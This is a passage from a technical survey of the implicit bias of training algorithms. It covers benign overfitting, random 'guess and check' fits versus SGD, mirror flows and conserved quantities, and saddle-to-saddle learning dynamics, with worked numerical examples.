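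The first gradient explains the collapsed case. The wrong labels cancel most of the signal, leaving it a singular value of about 0.1, while the shortcuts add up to a single singular value of about 12.5. Gradient descent keeps this 125-to-1 ratio, while spectral descent makes the two singular values equal.

Dispersed shortcuts produce about 100 singular values, and spectral descent raises all of them to 1. The signal also nearly cancels late in training. Giving it more weight helps the correctly labelled examples but hurts the mislabelled ones, whose share of the loss grows until the two groups balance. In this experiment, the leading term of the theorem by Braun and colleagues gives the signal a final coefficient of about 0.003, compared with 1 for each shortcut direction. If the shortcuts are exactly orthogonal, the signal's coefficient is zero.

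The strength of the shortcuts also matters. The table gives the theoretical test errors late in training for $n$ examples and a signal with $r$ equal singular values and Frobenius norm 1. It uses $D = d - r$ and omits constants in the exponents.

| Shortcuts | Strength | Gradient descent | Spectral descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | $n \ll \lambda^2 \ll rn$ and $\lambda^2 \ll \sqrt{nD}$ | $e^{-Dn/\lambda^4}$ | $e^{-D/n}$ |
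| Collapsed | $\sqrt{nD} \ll \lambda^2 \ll rn$ | $1/2$ | $e^{-D/n}$ |
| Dispersed | $n \ll \lambda^2 \ll D$ | $e^{-Dn/\lambda^2}$ | $e^{-n}$ |
| Dispersed | $\lambda^2 \gg D\sqrt n$ | $1/2$ | $e^{-n}$ |

With dispersed shortcuts, gradient descent performs better only at moderate strength. The rates in this case also assume that $\lambda$ is small compared with $\sqrt r\,D/n$.

In all the regimes in the table, the test error is much lower after a single step of spectral descent from zero than after long training, so stopping early helps. With dispersed shortcuts, that step can fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones, if $\lambda > 2\sqrt r$. With collapsed shortcuts, fitting the wrong labels in one step requires $\lambda^2$ to be at least of order $rn$, which is above the range in the table. The analysis covers a linear classifier trained on full batches, so it does not establish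 how the practical version of Muon behaves in deep networks.

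## Do the selected solutions predict well on new data?

The solution that training selects predicts well on new data only if the bias that selected it matches the data. In the running example $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, gradient descent from zero selects $(1,2)$. If the true coefficients are $(1,2)$, this solution predicts perfectly. If they are $(5,0)$, it predicts 1 for the input $(1,0)$, where the true value is 5. The selection theorem holds in both cases, so it is not enough to establish that the selected solution predicts well.

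Vardi describes how generalisation bounds based on norms or margins are usually used to connect the solution that training selects to its performance on new data. For linear predictors with weights of length at most $B$ and inputs of length at most $R$, the average loss on $n$ training examples and the expected loss on new data differ by at most about $BR/\sqrt n$, if the loss changes no faster than the prediction. A small norm therefore guarantees a small difference only when it is small relative to $\sqrt n/R$.

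The sparse-regression problem shows how a short solution can still predict badly. The Euclidean fit misses nine tenths of the signal, although its length is only about 0.32. The inputs have length about 32, so with 100 examples the bound is about 1. This is the typical size of a target, so the bound guarantees nothing. Margin bounds also exist for nonlinear networks, but Vardi notes that it is unclear whether they are tight enough to explain the sample sizes that work in practice.

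### When fitting noise does little harm

Real targets contain noise, and an interpolating solution fits all of it. Overfitting is benign if such a fit still predicts almost as well as the best possible predictor. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens for the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm.

The answer depends on the covariance of the inputs. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be its eigenvalues, which are the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions remain after the first $k$:

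$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2} .$$

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both simply count them. Now let $k$ be the smallest index for which $r_k$ is at least a fixed multiple of $n$. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$, fitting the noise raises the expected squared error by about

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac kn + \frac n{R_k}\right),$$

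up to constants. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating $k$ coefficients from $n$ examples.

The second term comes from the many weak directions, in which different inputs are nearly perpendicular. Let $a_i$ be the part of input $i$ in those directions. Fitting the noise $e_i$ on that example adds roughly $e_i a_i/\|a_i\|^2$ to the solution's coefficients. On a new input $a$, this changes the prediction by $e_i\,(a\cdot a_i)/\|a_i\|^2$, whose average square is about $\sigma^2/R_k$. Summing over the $n$ examples gives $\sigma^2 n/R_k$.

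The covariance is benign if, as $n$ grows,

$$\frac{r_0}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac kn \to 0, \qquad \frac n{R_k} \to 0 .$$

In words, there must be few strong directions and far more than $n$ weak ones. The total variance must also be small compared with $n$ times the largest eigenvalue, to preserve the signal.

With 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and 100,000 of variance 0.0001, both noise terms are 0.01 and $r_0/n$ is 0.02. If all 100,010 directions had variance 1 instead, noise would still do little harm, but the fit would miss about 99% of the true vector's squared length, because spreading the fit across so many equal directions would dilute the signal as much as the noise.

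The conditions are restrictive for a covariance that stays fixed as $n$ grows. For example, if the eigenvalues fall like $1/i^2$, then $r_k$ is about $k$, so $k$ has to grow in proportion to $n$ and the first noise term does not tend to zero.

The error that noise adds also helps explain double descent, in which test error peaks when a model has barely enough parameters to fit the data and then falls as the model grows. With 100 examples and independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, noise of variance 1 adds 10 to the expected squared error of a model with 90 coefficients and 11 for one with 110, but only 1.0 for one with 200 and 0.1 for one with 1,100.

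These results concern the Euclidean norm. For a bias towards sparse solutions, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that whether the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm overfits benignly can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

### Depth does not hide the noise better

*Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (Chatterji and Long, 2023) extends the analysis to fully connected linear networks of any depth, trained by gradient flow on squared loss. Linear models that fit the same data exactly differ only outside the span of the inputs, so the variance term in the error bound is the same at every depth and for every initialisation.

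The part of the solution outside the span adds at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{n}\;\|\text{part outside the span}\|^2 .$$

Chatterji and Long bound this part of the error for networks whose first and last layers start with random weights and whose middle layers start at the identity. If the network is wide enough and the last layer starts large enough, the extra error tends to zero as the first layer's initial scale does. Neither their bounds nor their simulations show a benefit from depth. Depth did help in matrix completion, but each measurement there gives only one entry of the matrix, while each example here gives every output for its input.

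In simulations with three-layer ReLU networks and 500 noisy examples, a larger first-layer initialisation increased the error, as in linear networks, but a larger last-layer initialisation did not.

### Drawing networks at random

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well on new data fill far more of the weight space than those that predict badly. If this is right, almost any method that finds a fit would find one that predicts well, so gradient descent may contribute little to how well the selected solutions predict.

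Chiang and colleagues used "guess and check", which draws all the weights at random and repeats until the network fits the training set. They took pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images and 10,000 test images. The network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. Some settings of these weights classify every training image correctly and every test image wrongly, but the networks found by guess and check were about as accurate on the test images as networks trained by SGD.

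Chiang and colleagues matched networks by their training loss, measured after normalising the weights. Without this matching, SGD did much better than random fitting, because most random fits had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024) found a further problem in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* when they repeated the experiment on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, fitting 2,000 networks with each method.

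| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | uniform on $[-1,1]$ | 82.8% |
| SGD | uniform on $[-1,1]$ | 83.6% |
| SGD | properly scaled | 96.3% |

Weights between $-1$ and $1$ are so large for this network that the loss is tiny once the predicted labels are correct, and SGD practically stops. Rescaling the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a ReLU layer by a positive number doesn't change any classification. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from the random fits, and it improved almost all of them. This evidence suggests that the optimiser matters a good deal, at least with 16 images.

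Guess and check is impractical for much larger training sets. If randomly drawn weights assigned labels as if by coin flips, they would fit 16 images once in 65,536 attempts and 32 images once in about four billion. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoids this problem by using the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy by steering a random walk away from combinations it has already visited often.

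They applied it to three small convolutional networks whose weights could only be $1$ or $-1$, using 30, 300 and 600 training images from ten classes. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This may reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with studies on larger data sets that favour the volume hypothesis, though networks with binary weights are an unusual test case.

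### Why a random fit can generalise

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random fits can predict well when a small network explains the data. Suppose a ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ approximates the true function to within half a chosen tolerance. Draw a larger network, of width $W$ and depth $D$, uniformly from all those with bounded weights that fit $n$ noiseless examples to within the tolerance. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which it misses the tolerance is at most about

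$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

up to constants and logarithms.

The proof compares the volume of bad fits with the volume of good ones. A network that is wrong on a fraction $t$ of inputs fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-t)^n \le e^{-tn}$, so the expected volume of bad fits shrinks exponentially with $n$. Good fits are plentiful because the large network can copy the small one with $w$ units in each layer and switch off the rest with strongly negative biases. The weights leading out of the switched-off units can then take any value.

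With $w = 10$ and $W = 1{,}000$, only about 11,000 of the 1,001,000 weights and biases in a middle layer have to lie near particular values. Constraining them introduces a factor exponential in about $wWD$, far smaller than the factor from constraining every weight.

The guarantee is still weak for wide networks. If the small and large networks both have depth 2 and the large one has width 1,000, the bound drops below 1 only after 40,000 examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms. That is fewer than the large network's million weights, but far more than the guess-and-check experiments used.

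Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change $m$ labels by a bounded amount. The bound becomes roughly $W(wD + m)d/n$ if the network has some spare width and the limit on the weights is large enough. If the share of changed labels stays constant as $n$ grows, the bound no longer tends to zero.

### Width and depth pull random fits in opposite directions

Matrix factorisation allows a sharper comparison because gradient descent's tendency towards low-rank solutions is well documented there. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove that guess and check generalises worse as the factorisation gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

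The effect of width follows from the central limit theorem. In a product of two random matrices, each entry is a sum of $k$ independent products, where $k$ is the width. As $k$ grows, the suitably scaled entries approach independent Gaussian numbers. In the limit, requiring some of them to match the observed entries gives no information about the others. But in experiments by Gunasekar and colleagues, gradient descent from a small initialisation recovered rank-2 matrices from a full-width factorisation, so the useful bias in wide factorisations comes from the optimiser.

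The architecture of a deep linear network biases it towards low rank before any training, because each added random factor tends to stretch the product's dominant direction more than the others. For $2\times2$ Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the second singular value to the first typically halves with every added layer, so ten layers bring it to around 0.001. A deep random product is therefore nearly rank 1, which helps if the target is also close to rank 1.

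Peleg and Hein's image experiments similarly separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the architecture, although depth had the opposite effect on accuracy. Greater width made SGD's solutions more accurate and left the accuracy of random fits about the same. Greater depth always made random fits less accurate, and it either lowered the accuracy of SGD's solutions or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of width to the optimiser and the effect of depth to the architecture, and they do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful. A preference for rank 1 has no obvious benefit for telling digits apart.

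### A learning problem that no regulariser explains

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, question whether an implicit regulariser is the right kind of explanation. They study stochastic convex optimisation, where each example defines a convex loss and SGD uses each example once. A standard argument that doesn't rely on an implicit regulariser shows that, if the gradients and weights are bounded, SGD's expected loss after $T$ examples is within a constant times $1/\sqrt T$ of the best possible for every such problem.

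Their first result rules out a single regulariser for all problems. Consider the loss

$$f(w) = \tfrac12\min_{s\ge0}\,(w - v_s)^\top\begin{pmatrix}1 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix}(w - v_s), \qquad v_s = (s, 1),$$

which is zero at every point $(s,1)$ with $s \ge 0$. The closest of these to the origin is $(0,1)$, but gradient flow from the origin first drifts to the right and ends at about $(0.19, 1)$. With the loss $\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2$, it ends at $(0,1)$. Both endpoints have zero loss in both problems, so a regulariser that governed both would have to be equal at the two points. A strictly convex function would be lower halfway between them, where the loss is also zero. Dauber and colleagues extend the construction to defeat any fixed regulariser that meets mild conditions.

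They then let the regulariser depend on the distribution of the examples. When the dimension is at least a small fraction of the number of examples, they construct a distribution on which SGD's endpoint varies almost arbitrarily with the sample. For any regulariser, a huge set of solutions does as well as SGD's on both training loss and penalty, with probability at least one tenth. The set is so rich that choosing from it by training loss alone could overfit on some other convex problem. So the fact that SGD's solution is in this set cannot explain why SGD generalises.

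The theorem does not cover regularisers that depend on the sample. Label noise in a diagonal network, for instance, penalises each coefficient according to the average squared size of its training inputs. But if any dependence on the sample is allowed, every algorithm has a regulariser that explains nothing, namely the function equal to 0 at whatever solution training returns and 1 everywhere else. A useful account has to describe the dependence in advance and prove separately that the favoured solutions predict well. Dauber and colleagues' result is also a worst case over convex problems, so a regulariser could still explain generalisation in a particular model on particular data.

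### Accurate but easy to fool

A solution can predict well on typical new inputs and still fail on inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that margin maximisation can cause this weakness in two-layer ReLU networks. When the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, small changes can flip the predictions of every network that satisfies the KKT conditions of the margin problem, even though robust networks exist that fit the same data. Frei and colleagues extended the result in 2023 to inputs drawn from clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. On such data, gradient flow finds a network that classifies new points from the clusters accurately but remains vulnerable to small changes.

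For a training set of 100 perpendicular cluster centres of length 1, half with each label, the network with the largest margin (counting biases among the weights) needs only two neurons. One neuron has a weight of about 0.5 along each positive centre and $-0.5$ along each negative centre, with a bias of about 0.5, so it outputs 1 on positive centres and 0 on negative ones. The other outputs 0 on positive centres and 1 on negative ones, and the network subtracts its output from the first neuron's.

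We can change any positive centre by subtracting 0.01 along every positive direction and adding 0.01 along every negative one. This change has length 0.1, but its hundred small effects add up. The positive neuron's output falls to 0.5 and the negative neuron's rises to 0.5, so a slightly larger change in the same direction flips the prediction. The same change works for all 50 positive centres. With $k$ clusters, the required length is $1/\sqrt k$. Random noise is much less dangerous because it rarely lines up with this direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random change of length 1 typically alters the output by about 0.1 or less.

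A robust alternative gives each centre $\mu_j$ its own neuron, $\max(0,\ \mu_j\cdot a - 0.5)$, with an output weight of the right sign. Any change to the input shorter than 0.5 leaves the correct neuron active and cannot activate another, so the prediction stays correct. But when this network is scaled to output 1 on each example, its squared weights sum to about 447, compared with 20 for the two-neuron network. Training that favours a large margin therefore favours the fragile two-neuron network.

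## Is there a common principle behind these results?

Most of the exact results above come from separate calculations for each model, but three ideas recur. The parameterisation changes the geometry in which the predictor moves, some functions of the weights stay constant during training, and small initial weights make a model learn in stages. Each idea now has general theorems, so we can check how widely it applies.

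### Changed geometry

In a diagonal network, gradient flow on the weights is a mirror flow on the coefficients, with $Q_\alpha$ as the regulariser. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, asked which other parameterisations have this property.

Write each coefficient as a function of the weights, $x_j = G_j(\theta)$, and let $g_j$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $x_j$. Gradient flow then obeys

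$$\dot\theta = -\sum_j g_j\,\nabla G_j(\theta),$$

so it always combines the same $d$ motions, one along each $\nabla G_j$. The parameterisation is commuting if the order of these motions never matters: following $\nabla G_i$ for time $s$ and then $\nabla G_j$ for time $t$ leads to the same weights as the reverse order. The test is the Lie bracket,

$$[\nabla G_i, \nabla G_j] = \nabla^2 G_j\,\nabla G_i - \nabla^2 G_i\,\nabla G_j,$$

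where $\nabla^2 G_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For short motions, the bracket gives the direction in which the two end points differ. A parameterisation commutes if every bracket is zero at every $\theta$.

When the order does not matter, the current weights depend only on the starting weights and the total pull on each coefficient, $-\int g_j\,dt$. Li and colleagues also assume that the vectors $\nabla G_j$ are linearly independent and that a mild condition holds on how long each motion can continue. They prove that the total pull is then the gradient of a convex function $R(x)$, so $x$ follows a mirror flow. $R$ depends on the parameterisation and the starting weights but not on the loss, and it is smallest at the starting coefficients. In linear regression, a flow that converges to a fit therefore ends at the fit with the smallest $R$.

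The theorem holds for any initialisation scale and any differentiable loss, even one that changes during training. With logistic loss, however, it describes only the training path, because there is no finite end point that could minimise $R$.

Squared coordinates pass the test at once. If $x_j = w_{+,j}^2 - w_{-,j}^2$, the second derivatives of $G_j$ involve only the two weights of coefficient $j$, and $\nabla G_i$ is zero in those positions, so both products vanish. For starting weights $p_j$ and $q_j$, both positive, the regulariser is

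$$R(x) = \frac14\sum_j\left(x_j\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{x_j}{2p_jq_j} - \sqrt{x_j^2 + 4p_j^2q_j^2} - x_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}\right).$$

The last term vanishes when $p_j = q_j$, which leaves $Q_\alpha$ up to constants.

### Why matrix factorisation fails the test

For $X = UU^\top$ with $2\times2$ matrices, a pull on the entry $X_{11}$ moves $U$ in the direction $AU$, and a pull on the off-diagonal entries moves it in the direction $BU$, where

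$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad BA = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bracket of the two motions is proportional to $(BA - AB)\,U$, which is not zero. To see the effect, start at $U = I$. Let the pull along $A$ last long enough to double the first row of $U$, and let the pull along $B$ last long enough to multiply $U$ by the matrix with 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.75 off it. The two orders give

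$$X = \begin{pmatrix}6.81&4.69\\4.69&3.81\end{pmatrix}\ \text{($A$ first)},\qquad X = \begin{pmatrix}8.50&3.75\\3.75&2.13\end{pmatrix}\ \text{($B$ first)}.$$

The total pull is the same in both cases, so a mirror flow would have reached the same $X$ both times. Li and colleagues prove that every open set of matrices $U$ contains a starting point from which some time-varying loss produces a flow that is not a mirror flow.

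A regulariser can still exist for particular measurements. If the measurement matrices commute, the loss depends only on the diagonal entries of $X$ in their shared eigenbasis. Those entries form a commuting parameterisation, which explains why the 2017 theorem on the nuclear norm holds when the measurement matrices commute.

Conversely, every mirror flow with a smooth function $R$ of the required type is the gradient flow of some commuting parameterisation. The proof uses Nash's embedding theorem, which places any curved space inside a flat space of higher dimension without changing lengths. A change of geometry can therefore produce a very wide range of regularisers. But the construction gives no usable formula, and the known natural examples are all separable, meaning that after a fixed linear change of coordinates, each coefficient has its own weights. Li and colleagues leave open whether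 a smooth commuting parameterisation on an open set can be non-separable.

Nonlinear units limit the principle further. Vardi and Shamir showed that for a single ReLU neuron with squared loss, no nontrivial regulariser describes the selected weights.

### Linear networks as tensors

Separable parameterisations cover more architectures than they might seem to. Yun and colleagues write a two-layer linear network as

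$$f(a) = v_1^\top M(a)\,v_2,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ contain the trained weights and the architecture determines how the input $a$ fills the matrix $M(a)$. For two inputs, a diagonal network and a convolutional network with full-width filters have

$$M_{\text{diag}}(a) = \begin{pmatrix}a_1&0\\0&a_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{conv}}(a) = \begin{pmatrix}a_1&a_2\\a_2&a_1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $L$ layers, $M(a)$ becomes a tensor, an array with $L$ indices, and the network multiplies it by one weight vector along each index.

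Their main theorems require that $M(a)$ split into perpendicular directions that do not depend on $a$, with strengths that are linear in $a$. The convolutional matrix above has the fixed directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with strengths $a_1+a_2$ and $a_1-a_2$. In these directions, the network is a diagonal network with inputs $a_1+a_2$ and $a_1-a_2$.

For squared loss, Yun and colleagues start the last layer at zero and give the other layers matching nonzero weights. They prove that gradient flow reaches a fit that minimises an explicit function in the new coordinates. This function is close to the weighted $\ell_1$ norm described earlier when the initialisation is small, and to a weighted Euclidean norm when it is large. The theorem includes the deep matrix factorisation result for commuting measurements as a special case.

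For exponential loss, the theorem again guarantees only a stationary point of the $2/L$ quasi-norm problem. It also assumes that the gradient with respect to the coefficients converges in direction. The version published in 2021 incorrectly stated that this assumption was unnecessary, an error that has since been corrected in the paper.

The running example $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$ shows three answers from tiny initial weights.

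| Two-layer linear network | Selected fit | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $(1, 2)$ | Euclidean norm |
| Diagonal | $(0, 2.5)$ | $\ell_1$ norm |
| Convolutional, full-width filter | $(1.67, 1.67)$ | $\ell_1$ norm of the Fourier coefficients |

The convolutional network treats the input $(1,2)$ as $3$ and $-1$, and it uses only the larger one.

The fully connected network also has a tensor form, but the directions of its $M(a)$ change with the input, so it needs a separate proof. Convolutional networks with narrow filters are harder to characterise. Yun and colleagues solve the case of a two-layer convolutional classifier trained on a single example $a$ with label 1. With a filter of width one, the coefficients converge to the direction of $a$. With width two, they converge to the direction of $2a$ plus its two neighbouring shifts if $a$ has a positive inner product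 with its shifted copy, and $2a$ minus those shifts if the inner product is negative. The width-two classifier is therefore a smoothed or sharpened copy of the input, depending on the data, and no common norm seems to describe both.

### Counting what training conserves

Lie brackets also determine how many quantities a network conserves. Marcotte and colleagues look for functions $h(\theta)$ that gradient flow keeps constant on every data set. They first write the network's output in terms of products of weights, $\phi_1(\theta), \phi_2(\theta), \dots$. For a linear network, these are the entries of the product of its weight matrices. For a two-layer ReLU network, they are the products of each neuron's input and output weights.

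Gradient flow can move only along combinations of the vectors $\nabla\phi_j$, so $\nabla h$ must be perpendicular to all of them. By alternating two such motions, however, a path can also advance in the direction of their bracket, so $\nabla h$ must be perpendicular to the brackets as well. This gives an algorithm:

1. Compute the dimension of the space that the vectors $\nabla\phi_j$ span at $\theta$.
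2. Add their brackets, then the brackets of those with the original vectors, and so on.
3. Stop when the dimension no longer grows around $\theta$.

The number of independent conserved quantities is the number of weights minus the final dimension. For the product $uv$, the only vector is $(v,u)$ and there is nothing to add, so the final dimension is 1. There is therefore $2 - 1 = 1$ conserved quantity, $u^2 - v^2$.

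| Network | Independent conserved quantities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear, $r$ hidden units | $r(r+1)/2$ | proof |
| Two-layer ReLU without biases, $r$ hidden units | $r$ | proof |
| Deeper linear and ReLU networks | only those already known | computation on small networks |

The first row assumes that $r$ is at most the number of inputs and outputs combined, and that the two weight matrices stacked together have full rank. The conserved quantities are the entries of the symmetric matrix that measures the imbalance between the two layers. A ReLU network conserves only the diagonal entries, one for each neuron. The ReLU count assumes that every neuron has nonzero input and output weights and a different boundary.

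These results cover squared and logistic loss and do not need a small initialisation. They do not cover cross-entropy with several classes, which can have additional conserved quantities. For example, the derivatives of that loss with respect to the outputs always sum to zero, so the sum of the output weights leaving each hidden unit is also conserved.

Exact conservation also requires gradient flow. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) extends the Lie-algebra method beyond ordinary Euclidean gradient flow. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) stresses that noisy finite steps can erase structure that gradient flow would preserve.

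### Why conserved quantities seldom fix the end point

A ReLU network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 1,100 weights and 100 conserved quantities. Fitting 50 examples adds 50 equations, so the possible end points typically form a 950-dimensional set.

Conserved quantities can restrict the predictor even less than they restrict the weights. A product of two $10\times10$ matrices has 200 weights and 55 conserved quantities. But every $10\times10$ matrix is a product of two balanced factors, so for a balanced start the 55 quantities exclude no predictor. The count also omits constraints that are not smooth functions of the weights, such as the sign of the determinant, which forced an unobserved entry to infinity in Razin and Cohen's example.

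The quantities conserved for every dataset also don't determine which fit a diagonal network selects, because they allow every coefficient vector. The selected fit is unique because the particular inputs add further conserved quantities. With $n$ fixed examples, the gradient flow combines only $n$ motions, one for each example. These motions commute, so they keep the weights on an $n$-dimensional surface, which usually contains only one fit. If the motions do not commute, their Lie brackets can add dimensions to the surface, as happens in matrix factorisation.

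A linear network with one hidden unit, $x_j = uv_j$, lies between these cases. The bracket of two of its motions rotates $v$, and therefore $x$, which violates a necessary condition that Li and colleagues prove for mirror flows. Yet the brackets add no new dimension to those the motions already span. Following the method of Marcotte and colleagues, let $2\delta$ be the conserved value of $u^2 - \|v\|^2$. The coefficients then obey

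$$\dot x = -\left(u^2 I + \frac{x x^\top}{u^2}\right)g,\qquad u^2 = \delta + \sqrt{\delta^2 + \|x\|^2} .$$

In this case, a conserved quantity determines the geometry, but the resulting dynamics are not a mirror flow. For balanced layers, rescaling time at a varying rate still gave an exact regulariser, so commuting is sufficient for a regulariser but not necessary.

### Learning in stages

The third principle concerns the path from a small initialisation. At a saddle point the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions, so training slows down nearby and eventually leaves. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, describe the whole path for squared loss and $x_j = u_jv_j$, with $u_j$ starting at $\sqrt2\,\alpha$ and $v_j$ at zero. As $\alpha$ tends to zero, with time measured in units of $\log(1/\alpha)$, the path converges to a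 sequence of sudden jumps between saddle points. This convergence holds at all times except the jump times.

Let $s_j$ be the total pull on coefficient $j$ so far. In the limit, $s_j$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, and a coefficient can be positive only when $s_j = 1$ and negative only when $s_j = -1$. The rule for the path is:

1. Wait at the current point until some $s_j$ would leave the interval from $-1$ to $1$.
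2. Jump to the point with the lowest loss at which $x_j \ge 0$ where $s_j = 1$, $x_j \le 0$ where $s_j = -1$, and all other coefficients are zero.
3. Repeat until the gradient vanishes.

The theorem assumes only that the inputs are in general position, which is true with probability one for continuous random inputs. The last point is the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. The theorem gives no bound on how small $\alpha$ must be, and in experiments the match worsened after each saddle point. Researchers in compressed sensing had already proposed the same algorithm for a different purpose.

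If the true coefficients are sparse, the inputs nearly preserve the length of sparse vectors, and the coefficients differ enough in size, then training learns them one at a time from largest to smallest. For other data, coefficients can also return to zero. Take two examples that require

$$3x_1 + x_2 = 1,\qquad x_2 + 1.2x_3 = 1 .$$

| Time, in units of $\log(1/\alpha)$ | Coefficients | Current pull | Total pull at the end of the stage |
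|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(3, 2, 1.2)$ | $(1, 0.67, 0.4)$ |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | $(0.33, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 1, 1.2)$ | $(1, 1, 0.8)$ |
| after 0.67 | $(0, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0.8)$ |

The first coefficient grows and then disappears when the second one alone can fit both examples.

A common account of learning in stages gives the wrong prediction here. On that account, training leaves each saddle point in the direction in which the loss curves down most steeply. In a diagonal network, this means adding the coefficient with the largest current pull. At the second stage that is $x_3$, and the path would end at $(0.33, 0, 0.83)$, whose $\ell_1$ norm is 1.17 instead of 1. Pesme and Flammarion note that this rule amounts to orthogonal matching pursuit, an older greedy algorithm that need not find the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. The rule fails because it considers only the current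 pull, while the weights behind $x_2$ had already grown during the first stage and had less left to grow.

The same conflict arises for matrices. If the three coefficients are the diagonal entries of $X = UU^\top$, the measurements commute, and gradient flow from a tiny multiple of the identity ends at $\operatorname{diag}(0,1,0)$. Greedy Low-Rank Learning, which uses only the current gradient, ends at $\operatorname{diag}(0.33, 0, 0.83)$, which has a higher rank and a larger nuclear norm. This does not contradict the theorem of Li, Luo and Lyu, whose local-minimum condition fails here, as it did in the earlier diagonal example. It does show that the stages alone do not determine the solution, since the geometry determines which stage comes next here.

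### Stages in other architectures

Saddle points of this kind are common because wide networks contain narrow ones. A ReLU or linear hidden unit whose input and output weights are all zero has zero gradient, so it stays inactive. A point where a narrow network can no longer improve is therefore also a stationary point of the wide network, even if an extra unit could lower the loss.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) use saddle-to-saddle dynamics to build a common framework for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. They call a solution simple if a network can express it with few hidden units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. Linear networks, for example, learn solutions of increasing rank.

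Learning that starts with few units does not always end with the fewest possible. For example, the diagonal network did not select the sparsest fit in the earlier regression with three coefficients.

For deep ReLU networks, the proofs cover less of training. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study how gradient descent first leaves the saddle point at zero. In the optimal escape direction, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other. This factor is 1 at the first layer, where the bound is trivial, and reaches 2 only at layer 16. They suggest that training then passes through further saddle points, but the bound covers only the first escape.

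Training can also discover the relevant inputs in stages. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, define the "leap" of a target function, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that training must discover at once. The function $a_1 + a_1a_2 + a_1a_2a_3$ has leap 1, because each term adds one input to those already found, while $a_1a_2a_3$ alone has leap 3. They conjecture that with $d$ inputs the training time grows like $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 inputs, the second function would take about a thousand times longer to learn. They prove a version for two-layer networks on Gaussian data, for a class of target functions and under technical assumptions about how SGD runs. The result predicts when training finds the relevant inputs but does not give a regulariser for the final weights.

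Nor does a sequence of stages have to reach a fit, as the three points in a V that Boursier and Flammarion studied illustrate.
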